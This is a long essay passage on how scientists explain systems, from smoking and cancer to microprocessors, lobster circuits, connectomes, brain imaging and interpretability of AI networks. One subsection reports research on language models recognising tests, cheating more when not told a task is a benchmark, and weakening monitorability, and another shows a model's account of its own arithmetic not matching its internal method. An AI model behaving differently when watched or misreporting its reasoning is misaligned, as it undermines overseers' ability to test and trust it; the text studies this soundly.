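By this standard, an input-output explanation can be genuine. A listener points left because the sound reached the left ear first, and would have pointed right if the experimenter had delayed the left earphone instead. Likewise, withholding water explains why Skinner's subjects drank. A mere correlation doesn't meet the standard. People can use a barometer to predict storms, but they can't prevent a storm by moving the needle.

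Mechanists can accept this because, following the philosopher Wesley Salmon, they distinguish explaining something by its earlier causes from explaining it by its internal workings. Heating a balloon explains why it expanded, and the faster movement of the gas molecules explains how heating made it expand. Someone who knows only that the balloon was heated has a real explanation of the expansion, but can't explain how heat causes it.

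In medicine, demanding a mechanism before accepting a cause can cost lives. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and Hill then followed some 40,000 British doctors. In 1956 they reported these yearly death rates from lung cancer among the men:

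| Smoking | Deaths per 1,000 men |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Light | 0.47 |
| Moderate | 0.86 |
| Heavy | 1.66 |

The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how much such a gene would have to do. Suppose smoking is harmless, a proportion $a$ of smokers and a smaller proportion $b$ of non-smokers carry the gene, and the risk of cancer is $p_1$ with the gene and $p_0$ without it. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is then

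$$R = \frac{p_0 + a(p_1-p_0)}{p_0 + b(p_1-p_0)} \le \frac{a}{b}.$$

Heavy smokers died of lung cancer about 24 times as often as non-smokers. The gene would therefore have to be at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers, so no more than about 4 per cent of non-smokers could carry it. Nobody had found such a gene. Cornfield's argument made Fisher's suggestion much less plausible, though it did not prove him wrong, and it required no theory of how smoke causes cancer.

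The United States Surgeon General accepted in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Some of the evidence came from experiments in which researchers produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on mice. But the details of the mechanism came much later. In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues found that a chemical formed from tobacco smoke attaches to p53, a gene that helps prevent tumours, at the places where lung cancers often have mutations.

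Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, argues that medical researchers should look for mechanisms but should not require one before accepting a cause. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis found that deaths from childbed fever fell when medical students disinfected their hands. Many doctors resisted this finding because they could not see how it could be true. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that establishing a cause requires evidence of a mechanism as well as statistics. Broadbent replies that, by this standard, doctors would have been right to keep ignoring Semmelweis until someone discovered germs, however many lives disinfection saved.

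Knowing part of a mechanism can also mislead. Doctors understood how acid damages the stomach and thought bacteria could not live there, so many were sceptical when researchers suggested that bacteria cause most ulcers. One of those researchers, Barry Marshall, drank a solution of the bacteria, developed an inflamed stomach and recovered after taking antibiotics.

But purely statistical conclusions can also be wrong. Several studies seemed to show that hormone replacement therapy protects women from heart disease, until later studies found the opposite. The most important evidence against the earlier conclusion came from large randomised trials, in which researchers assigned the treatment by chance. These trials didn't depend on knowing the mechanism either, so the earlier studies failed mainly because they hadn't controlled well enough for other differences between the women.

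Knowing mechanisms is more useful for anticipating effects that nobody has yet measured. Broadbent mentions beta blockers, which seemed to prevent fatal heart attacks after surgery but turned out to increase deaths overall, partly by causing strokes. Beta blockers lower blood pressure, which can reduce blood flow to the brain. A doctor who knew this would have had a reason to check for strokes before recommending the drugs.

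## Where access to the brain's internals falls short

Crick wanted scientists to study the inside of the brain because behaviour alone was consistent with too many theories. But a researcher can measure every part of a system and still not know how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this on a system engineers already understand completely, the processor of an early games console. They studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience and compared the results with how the chip works.

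### The chip and its three games

The chip was the MOS 6502, which also ran the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had dissolved its casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A program can use this map of connections to simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as three behaviours of one animal.

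A successful analysis should have led towards the description of such a chip that engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next one. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

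| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor helps with some simple step, such as adding two binary digits. A transistor counted in the second row may matter for only one of the games because that game happens to need the step before its first picture and the others do not. The transistor is not specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, and it might matter for a fourth game too.

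The other analyses also found patterns, most of which were misleading or told the researchers little:

| Analysis | Apparent result | What the chip is really like |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | There are several types | There is only one physical type |
| Compare switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors are tuned to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
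| Average the activity in each region | Regions have their own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | In Pitfall, the accumulator does not affect the registers | It does |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both signals exist, but they explain little about the processing |

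The test in the fourth row, known as Granger causality, also got some things right, including the influence of the registers on the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. But someone who didn't already know the answer could not have told the correct arrows from the wrong ones.

The simulation let Jonas and Kording predict and control the chip's behavior as well as anyone could want. They could have found the effect of damaging any transistor by disabling it and running the program again. But they still couldn't work out the chip's instructions, registers and adders from their data.

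### Is a chip a fair model of a brain?

Brains differ from processors in several ways. Neurons vary continuously, have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel, and they evolved instead of being designed by a small team. Jonas and Kording accepted that people should be careful about generalising from one to the other, but pointed out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor where a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, it does nothing at random, and the experimenter can observe and change all of it. Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect the same methods to be more informative about brains.

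This is a good answer to the objection that the chip was too hard a test, but it doesn't address the fact that a processor is a general-purpose machine. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program on the cartridge, so a search among the transistors was never likely to find the difference. A worm's touch neuron has a much narrower job, and silencing it reveals something about that job. The study is therefore a stronger warning about brain areas that contribute to many abilities than about small, specialised circuits.

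Jonas and Kording also used the methods without a theory of what the chip might contain. They said that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them, and that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Their results are therefore evidence against collecting data in the hope that a theory will emerge, but much weaker evidence against studying a system's internals to answer a specific question.

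### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Even when researchers have a good theory of a circuit, recordings of its activity may not determine how it is set up. The lobster stomach circuit, whose simulated versions produced similar rhythms from different parts, shows how severe this can be. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) gave every version the same layout, with a pacemaker cell, two follower cells and seven inhibitory connections. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of one follower and six of the other. Four of the connections could take five different strengths, and the other three could take six. That makes

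$$(5\times5\times6)\times 5^4\times 6^3 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

circuits.

In a living lobster, the three types of cell fire in bursts, always in the same order. About 4 million of the simulated circuits, or 20 per cent, fired in this order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of these circuits' rhythms, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages.

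The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to hold the receiving cell close to its inhibited voltage. The seventh, between the two followers, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters. An investigator can therefore infer something about one connection from the rhythm, but very little about the other six.

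So underdetermination remains even inside the nervous system. A physiologist who records the rhythm with electrodes there is still inferring the circuit's settings from its output. Unlike the two counters, these circuits are not behaviourally equivalent, because they may react differently when something disturbs them. Real crab circuits that had looked alike behaved differently when heated. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) describes a gentler method, in which an experimenter injects current into a cell and measures how far the rhythm shifts, which can reveal the strength of the connections.

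The simulations show only what could happen in a lobster. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether real circuits differ as much as the simulated ones, and considered the matter still open. Physiologists who measured the currents in the same identified neuron in different animals found large, severalfold differences, but these were much smaller than the range Prinz and colleagues tried. The basic result has held up in other models. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), simulated circuits with closely matched timing still covered more than 94 per cent of the permitted range for 7 of their 15 settings.

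### Worm, fly and mouse

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain, or part of one, and the connections between them. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a nearly complete connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Three decades later, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues wrote in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that scientists' understanding of how this structure produces the worm's behaviour was still "frustratingly incomplete".

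One reason is that the map shows where neurons touch but not everything that passes between them. It does not show how readily each neuron responds, and it omits chemicals that drift between neurons with no direct connection. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often differed from what the researchers had expected from the wiring, partly because of these chemicals.

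In October 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model by treating every neuron as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. Apart from the wiring, they used only estimates of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted other neurons that respond to sugar and that a fly needs to start feeding. They checked further predictions by activating neurons in living flies with light. The wiring therefore helped a great deal in predicting activity along the fairly direct route from tasting to feeding, even though the model's neurons were very crude.

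Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They then trained it to detect movement, using the training to estimate the properties missing from the wiring map. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the researchers hadn't fitted it to those measurements. But choosing to train it on movement detection required knowing what this part of the brain is for, which biologists had learned largely from experiments on how flies see and turn. The researchers expect the method to work best where each neuron connects to only a few others, as is usual in brains.

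The map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025, comes with recordings of neural activity, which the fly map lacks. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) describes artificial networks whose starting connections follow the measured wiring of nearly 12,000 of these cells. These networks did better on decision tasks than networks without such constraints. The result is useful for building networks, but it isn't a prediction about the mouse.

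The more striking predictions for this piece of cortex came from a model built without using the wiring. Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on videos and the neural responses to them, in effect treating each neuron as a black box. The network predicted how the neurons would respond to new kinds of video, such as moving dots. It also predicted some anatomical facts, including cell types, so its internal numbers evidently captured something about the tissue, but they did not describe how the cortex produces the responses.

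### How many recordings a map needs

A very small example shows why wiring alone can leave activity undecided. Suppose that a neuron excites itself through a connection of known strength 1, and that $g$ is its unknown responsiveness. If its activity is $x$ and its outside input is $u$, then

$$x_{\text{next}} = g\,x + u.$$

Ten steps after a brief input, only 0.1 per cent of the neuron's activity remains if $g = 0.5$. If $g = 0.95$, 60 per cent remains, so the neuron could serve as a short-term memory. If $g = 1.1$, the activity has grown to 2.6 times its original size. The map is the same in all three cases, but a single recording from the neuron would distinguish them.

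Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, examined how far this extends to large networks. They simulated a "teacher" network to represent the real brain and a "student" network with the same connections but different neuron properties. They then trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and checked whether the rest matched as well. The wiring alone was often not enough, but when the student was trained on recordings from a small subset of neurons, its other neurons usually matched the teacher's too.

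The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns make up the activity, not on how many neurons there are. Imagine 1,000 neurons whose activity is always a mixture of three patterns $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$:

$$x_i(t) = a_i z_1(t) + b_i z_2(t) + c_i z_3(t).$$

If the coefficients are known, recordings from three suitably chosen neurons give three equations for the three patterns, which then determine the activity of the other 997 neurons. Real networks are more complicated, and some of the coefficients have to be learned along with the patterns, but the same principle explains why adding neurons need not make the problem harder.

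This is encouraging for predicting brain activity, because nobody can record from every neuron in a large brain. But the student began with a perfect map and the right kind of equation for its neurons, which no neuroscientist has. Even if the student matched its teacher in every neuron, researchers would be in roughly the same position as Jonas and Kording, who had a perfect simulation of their chip and still needed to explain it.

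### From an active region to a mental process

Most research on the human brain is much coarser than this. Brain scanners measure changes in blood flow that accompany the activity of many thousands of neurons at once. Inferring a mental process from an active region is called reverse inference, and it is not logically valid, because the region may also be active for other reasons. For example, if an area that has often been active in studies of emotion becomes active while people make moral judgements in a scanner, it does not follow that emotion played a part in their judgements.

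In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack asked how much such an inference is worth. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, took as an example Broca's area, a region at the front of the left side of the brain that textbooks associate with language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a 20-millimetre cube there:

| | Language studies | Other studies |
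|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in $166/869 = 19.1$ per cent of the language comparisons and $199/2353 = 8.5$ per cent of the others. Let $L$ mean that a task involves language and $A$ that the region is active. Bayes' theorem, which shows how evidence should change a probability, gives

$$P(L\mid A) = \frac{P(A\mid L)\,P(L)}{P(A\mid L)\,P(L) + P(A\mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L)}.$$

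If a researcher thought beforehand that language was as likely as not to be involved, the result is

$$P(L\mid A) = \frac{0.191\times0.5}{0.191\times0.5 + 0.085\times0.5} \approx 0.69.$$

The scan has raised the probability that language was involved from 50 to 69 per cent. A researcher who had started at 20 per cent, perhaps because the task used only pictures, would end at 36 per cent and should still think language was probably not involved. In both cases the activity multiplies the odds by about 2.3, which statisticians conventionally call weak evidence.

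Most of the comparisons that activated this region did not concern language, so the region is not very selective. Activation in a smaller area is stronger evidence. It raises the odds that a task involves language by a factor of 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube, but by only 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one. Broca's area as anatomists usually draw it is about as big as a 28-millimetre cube. These figures also depend on which experiments the database contains and how it classifies them. "Language" covers everything from spelling to grammar, so even a sound inference that a task involves language would leave most of a psychologist's question unanswered.

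Poldrack did not conclude that researchers should give up reverse inference, and he noted that inferences from behaviour to mental processes have the same weakness. A slow answer, for example, can have many causes. But the two kinds of evidence can support each other. If an independent sign of language, such as a characteristic pattern of errors, also multiplied the odds by 2.3, the two together would raise the probability from 50 to 84 per cent.

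Henson (2006) proposed a way to use brain scans to choose between psychological theories without knowing what any region does. Suppose one theory holds that finding a face familiar and remembering where one met the person are weaker and stronger forms of one process, while another holds that they are two processes. If finding a face familiar activates region X more and region Y less than remembering the meeting place does, that is evidence against the one-process theory, as long as activity in each region rises with the strength of the process.

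### Should the study of behaviour come first?

Neurophysiologists draw reverse inferences from single cells too. In the 1990s, researchers found that some neurons in monkeys, called "mirror neurons", fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Many people concluded that these cells enable a monkey to understand what the other is doing. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments did not separately test whether the monkeys understood the actions they saw.

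Krakauer and colleagues think this mistake is typical of a field that has excellent tools for changing neurons and too little interest in what animals do. When an experiment shows that silencing a circuit stops a behaviour, researchers may write that the circuit "underlies" or "mediates" it. Krakauer and colleagues call such verbs filler because using them only repeats the causal result. In their view, interventions on neurons test causes, but understanding comes from breaking a behaviour down into its component processes. They say this work should mostly come before the search for neurons.

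"Neuroscience Needs Behavior" argues that researchers should study behaviour carefully before looking for the neural mechanisms behind it. Its best examples are cases where this kind of work guided the search. Physiologists would hardly have recognised the owl's circuit for locating sounds without Jeffress's model. In Parkinson's disease, a loss of dopamine makes people move slowly, but knowing this does not explain why the loss slows them. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that they had become less willing, without realising it, to put effort into moving fast. Other researchers then looked for and found cells in mice that affect the vigour of movement.

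Weakly electric fish find prey in the dark by sensing how it distorts an electric field they produce. For years, physiologists studied these fish by distorting the field around the whole body. Researchers later tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and calculated the signals reaching their skin. This showed that prey distorts only a small patch of the field, and that the fish had been treating the experimenters' signals as messages from other fish. When researchers then used small, local distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier experiments had missed.

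Krakauer and colleagues also thought that the microprocessor study looked at the wrong kind of behaviour, because it used ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. They wrote that an engineer trying to copy the console would begin with what happens on the screen and how it responds to the joystick. That would help to explain the games, but it is less clear that it would explain the chip, because a quite different processor could run the same games. Someone who knew every rule of Donkey Kong would know a lot about the program but almost nothing about the chip's registers.

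The neuroscientist György Buzsáki defends nearly the opposite order. Buzsáki (2020) argued that researchers should begin with the brain's own activity and derive their concepts from it, instead of searching the brain for counterparts to inherited words such as "attention". Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, replied that he was too pessimistic about psychology's concepts and wrong to put the hardware first. David Poeppel was also one of Krakauer's co-authors. The case of Molaison's memory shows that Buzsáki's worry about inherited concepts is reasonable, but that case also depended on Milner's behavioural tests.

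Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, accepts much of Krakauer and colleagues' argument but asks how to choose which behaviour to study. Most behaviours have no theory like Jeffress's to guide an experimenter. Krakauer and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that help an animal survive in its native habitat, but Froemke doubts that people, or laboratory mice bred indoors for generations, have one. Some very artificial experiments have also been very informative. In 1998 Paul Hofman and colleagues fitted four adults with moulds that changed the shape of their outer ears. At first the participants could hardly judge the height of a sound's source, but they relearned this over several weeks. They could locate sounds normally as soon as the moulds came out, so their brains must have kept the old mapping along with the new one.

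Behavioural tests can also miss the effects of a change in the brain. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, which a long line of research had linked to the hormone oxytocin. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred voles without the usual oxytocin receptor and found that they still preferred their partners in the standard test. When a later study from the same group let the voles live together for only six hours before the test, instead of days, the preference did not appear. Only about half the pups of the altered mothers survived, compared with nearly all those of normal mothers. Froemke concludes that one convenient measure should not stand in for something as complicated as a social bond.

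Studying behaviour also doesn't always show physiologists what to look for. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues found neurons near the rat's hippocampus that fire whenever the animal reaches any of a set of evenly spaced points that form a triangular grid across the floor. Decades of maze experiments with rats, including Tolman's, had given people reason to expect some kind of map in the brain, but not a grid like this. Researchers have been trying ever since to establish what the rat uses the grid for, and they have had to go back to watching rats find their way to do so.

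## AI systems studied from outside and from inside

All three methods that Crick asked for in 1979 are easy to apply to an artificial neural network. An engineer can list every connection to a unit, or switch off any group of units and leave the rest exactly as they were. Such a network is a long calculation with two sorts of number. Weights correspond roughly to the strengths of connections between nerve cells, and stay fixed once training is over. Activations are the intermediate results, which change with every input. In a simple design, an artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and replaces a negative total with zero:

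$$a = \max(0,\ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

A researcher can read every weight and activation in a neural network, change any of them, and rerun the same input from exactly the same starting state. Neuroscientists do not have this kind of access to a rat's brain. Yet networks are still hard to explain, which suggests that lack of access is not the only thing that keeps neuroscientists from understanding brains.

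Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts its weights by small amounts to reduce its errors, and nobody decides what any particular weight is for. Researchers therefore have no designers' account of the weights to check their explanations against. Jonas and Kording had such an account for a microprocessor, although they could not explain the chip from complete measurements of it. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. Other researchers study the same networks only through inputs and outputs, so the two approaches can be compared on one system.

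### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and on the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned this law. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets stood still.

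The researchers then trained the network a little further on a new task, using a small sample of the forces acting on planets, and had it fill in the rest, which it did badly. To find the rule its answers followed, they used a program that searches for the formula that fits them best. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A simple method that started from the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

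This evidence comes from outside the network, although the researchers had to retrain the network to get it. They treated the whole learning procedure as the black box, with a small set of examples as its input and a set of predictions as its output. They could not tell from orbits alone whether the network used Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force, because both give the same paths. They could tell from forces, which are not part of Kepler's laws.

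Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on games of Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. The networks chose legal moves nearly all the time. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. This resembles Moore's method of merging states that behave alike, except that two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. A network that had merged them completely would eventually choose an illegal move. The experiment probably shows which distinctions the network carries over to a new task, and the network may track others.

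### What the orbit networks contained

The force experiment did not show why the network had failed or what it had learned instead. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by examining the inside of the original network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, which started out random. The initial codes held no information about which intervals were close together in space, so the network had to learn this from the data. Liu and colleagues read positions from the trained codes with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations chosen to match some quantity as well as possible. The probe recovered only about 86 per cent of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. With positions this imprecise, the network could hardly calculate distances or their squares.

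The researchers then trained new networks on simpler data, with one planet per system and coordinates as ordinary numbers. They varied how many past positions each network could use. The table gives the share of variation that probes recovered:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A network given a long record of positions in an orbit seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. If it sees only two positions, it has too little data to fit an ellipse, and the force becomes much easier to read from its activations.

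The force result is weaker than it looks. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short and the planet's mass is 1, any accurate prediction satisfies

$$\vec r_{\text{next}} - 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}} + \vec r_{\text{previous}} \approx \vec F\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

A probe that can read the last two positions and the predicted one can compute the force by adding and subtracting them, however the network made its prediction. A better test of whether the network uses the force would be to change the activations that encode it and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

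Looking inside the network suggested what it had learned in place of Newton's law, which its wrong answers about forces could not. But the networks with long records, which resemble Kepler in fitting ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the errors in each one. Those networks are the better choice for someone who only wants to know where a planet will be.

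### When a model recognises a test

Developers test AI systems to try to predict how they will behave in ordinary use. This works only if the test resembles ordinary use in every respect that affects behaviour. Language models can often recognise a test, and some behave differently when they do.

Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This does not show that the model behaved better because of it. But suppose that some model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the cases that it takes for tests and in 10 per cent of all others. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests, the tests will show a rate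 of

$$0.96\times 1\% + 0.04\times 10\% \approx 1.4\%.$$

If the system mistakes one ordinary task in twenty for a test, the rate in ordinary use will be about 9.6 per cent, roughly seven times the 1.4 per cent found in tests. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1.4 per cent more precisely.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests at OpenAI and in similar situations in real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to decide what to do when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference,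 but telling it a correct or a wrong purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

Mentioning a test did change another model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figure fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

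These experiments treat signs of a test as an additional input and vary them, as Ashby advised when predictions fail. But researchers can vary only the signs they have thought of. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers instead changed activity inside the model. They found patterns of activation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to recognising artificial situations, weakened them and ran the tests again. Misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some tests. This method did not require a list of every clue that might reveal a test, but it did require finding the right patterns.

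Developers also monitor models in use. Typically, one AI model reads a second model's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, and can stop the second model before it does harm. AISI reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. This monitoring also treats the reasoning text as useful evidence of how the model reaches its decisions, which it is not always.

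### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools (add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens), but they found that it had used a different method internally.

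Their first step was to find units that people can interpret. Single neurons in language models often respond to several things that seem to have nothing in common. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction in the plane formed by the two activations:

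$$(1,\,0),\qquad (-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The reading for a concept, which measures how strongly it is present, is the sum of each neuron's activation times the matching coordinate of the concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, the activations are 1 and 0, and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative readings leaves only the first concept, which is correct. But the first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts, so it doesn't represent any single one. If the first two concepts occur together, both of their readings fall to 0.5, so the arrangement works only when few concepts are present at once.

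Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the layers of neurons in the language model Haiku. The second network had 30 million units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. To label a feature, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most. One feature was active when the model had to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

The next step was to trace how the features affect one another. Language models also contain attention layers, which move information from one word to another. The researchers recorded where attention moved information for a particular prompt and kept that fixed. The direct effects of earlier features on a later one then simply add up. If $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{st}$ is the weight of its connection to feature $t$, the total input to $t$ is

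$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{st} + \text{error},$$

where the error covers whatever the imitation misses. Drawing an arrow for each large term gives an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the answer. The researchers removed weak arrows and grouped similar features by hand.

For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One used rough sizes and led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, and the model never needs to carry the 1.

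The two-path method would be very hard to discover from the model's answers. It gives 95, as carrying does, and even the mistakes can look the same. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a model whose rough estimate was 88 instead of 92. A large collection of errors might separate the two methods, because forgetting to carry can't affect a sum such as 31 + 42, while a bad estimate can. But someone would first have to think of the two-path method, and the model would have to make enough mistakes.

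Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain their working, but it learned to add through many small adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Nothing in this training forced its description to match its method. The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds. Crick thought much the same of people's explanations of their own decisions.

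### Testing the graph

An attribution graph describes the imitation, and Haiku itself might work differently. To check, the researchers changed activations in Haiku and compared the effects with the graph's predictions.

The researchers tested addition with a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. The researchers had not worked out how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

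The model also completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained an intermediate step for Texas. Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento". Without examining the model's internal mechanisms, a psychologist could not rule out that it had only memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin. The graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so in this case the model both reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut.

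The work on poetry recalls Lashley's argument that speakers prepare several words in advance. Haiku continued a line ending in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them at the line break made other endings more likely, but suppressing them at any other word had no effect. Lashley had to infer such plans from slips of the tongue, while Lindsey and colleagues could suppress them and observe the effect. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the imitation may have missed the relevant features.

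The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even a successful graph shows only a small part of the computation. It takes as given how attention moves information, so it cannot explain why attention moved one thing and not another. Some of the checks are less independent than they appear, because the method holds earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees a few of the predicted effects. The researchers most trust changes in the model's answers, which holding those layers fixed cannot guarantee.

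Since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), other researchers have been able to draw such graphs for models whose weights are public.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Passing an intervention test does not prove that an explanation is the only one possible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs $A$ and $B$ is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler logical steps, including

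$$(A \text{ or } B)\ \text{and not}\ (A \text{ and } B)$$

and

$$(A \text{ and not } B)\ \text{or}\ (B \text{ and not } A).$$

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still got every answer right when the rest was removed. They found 85 circuits and could label the neurons in each as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions just as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

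As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach.

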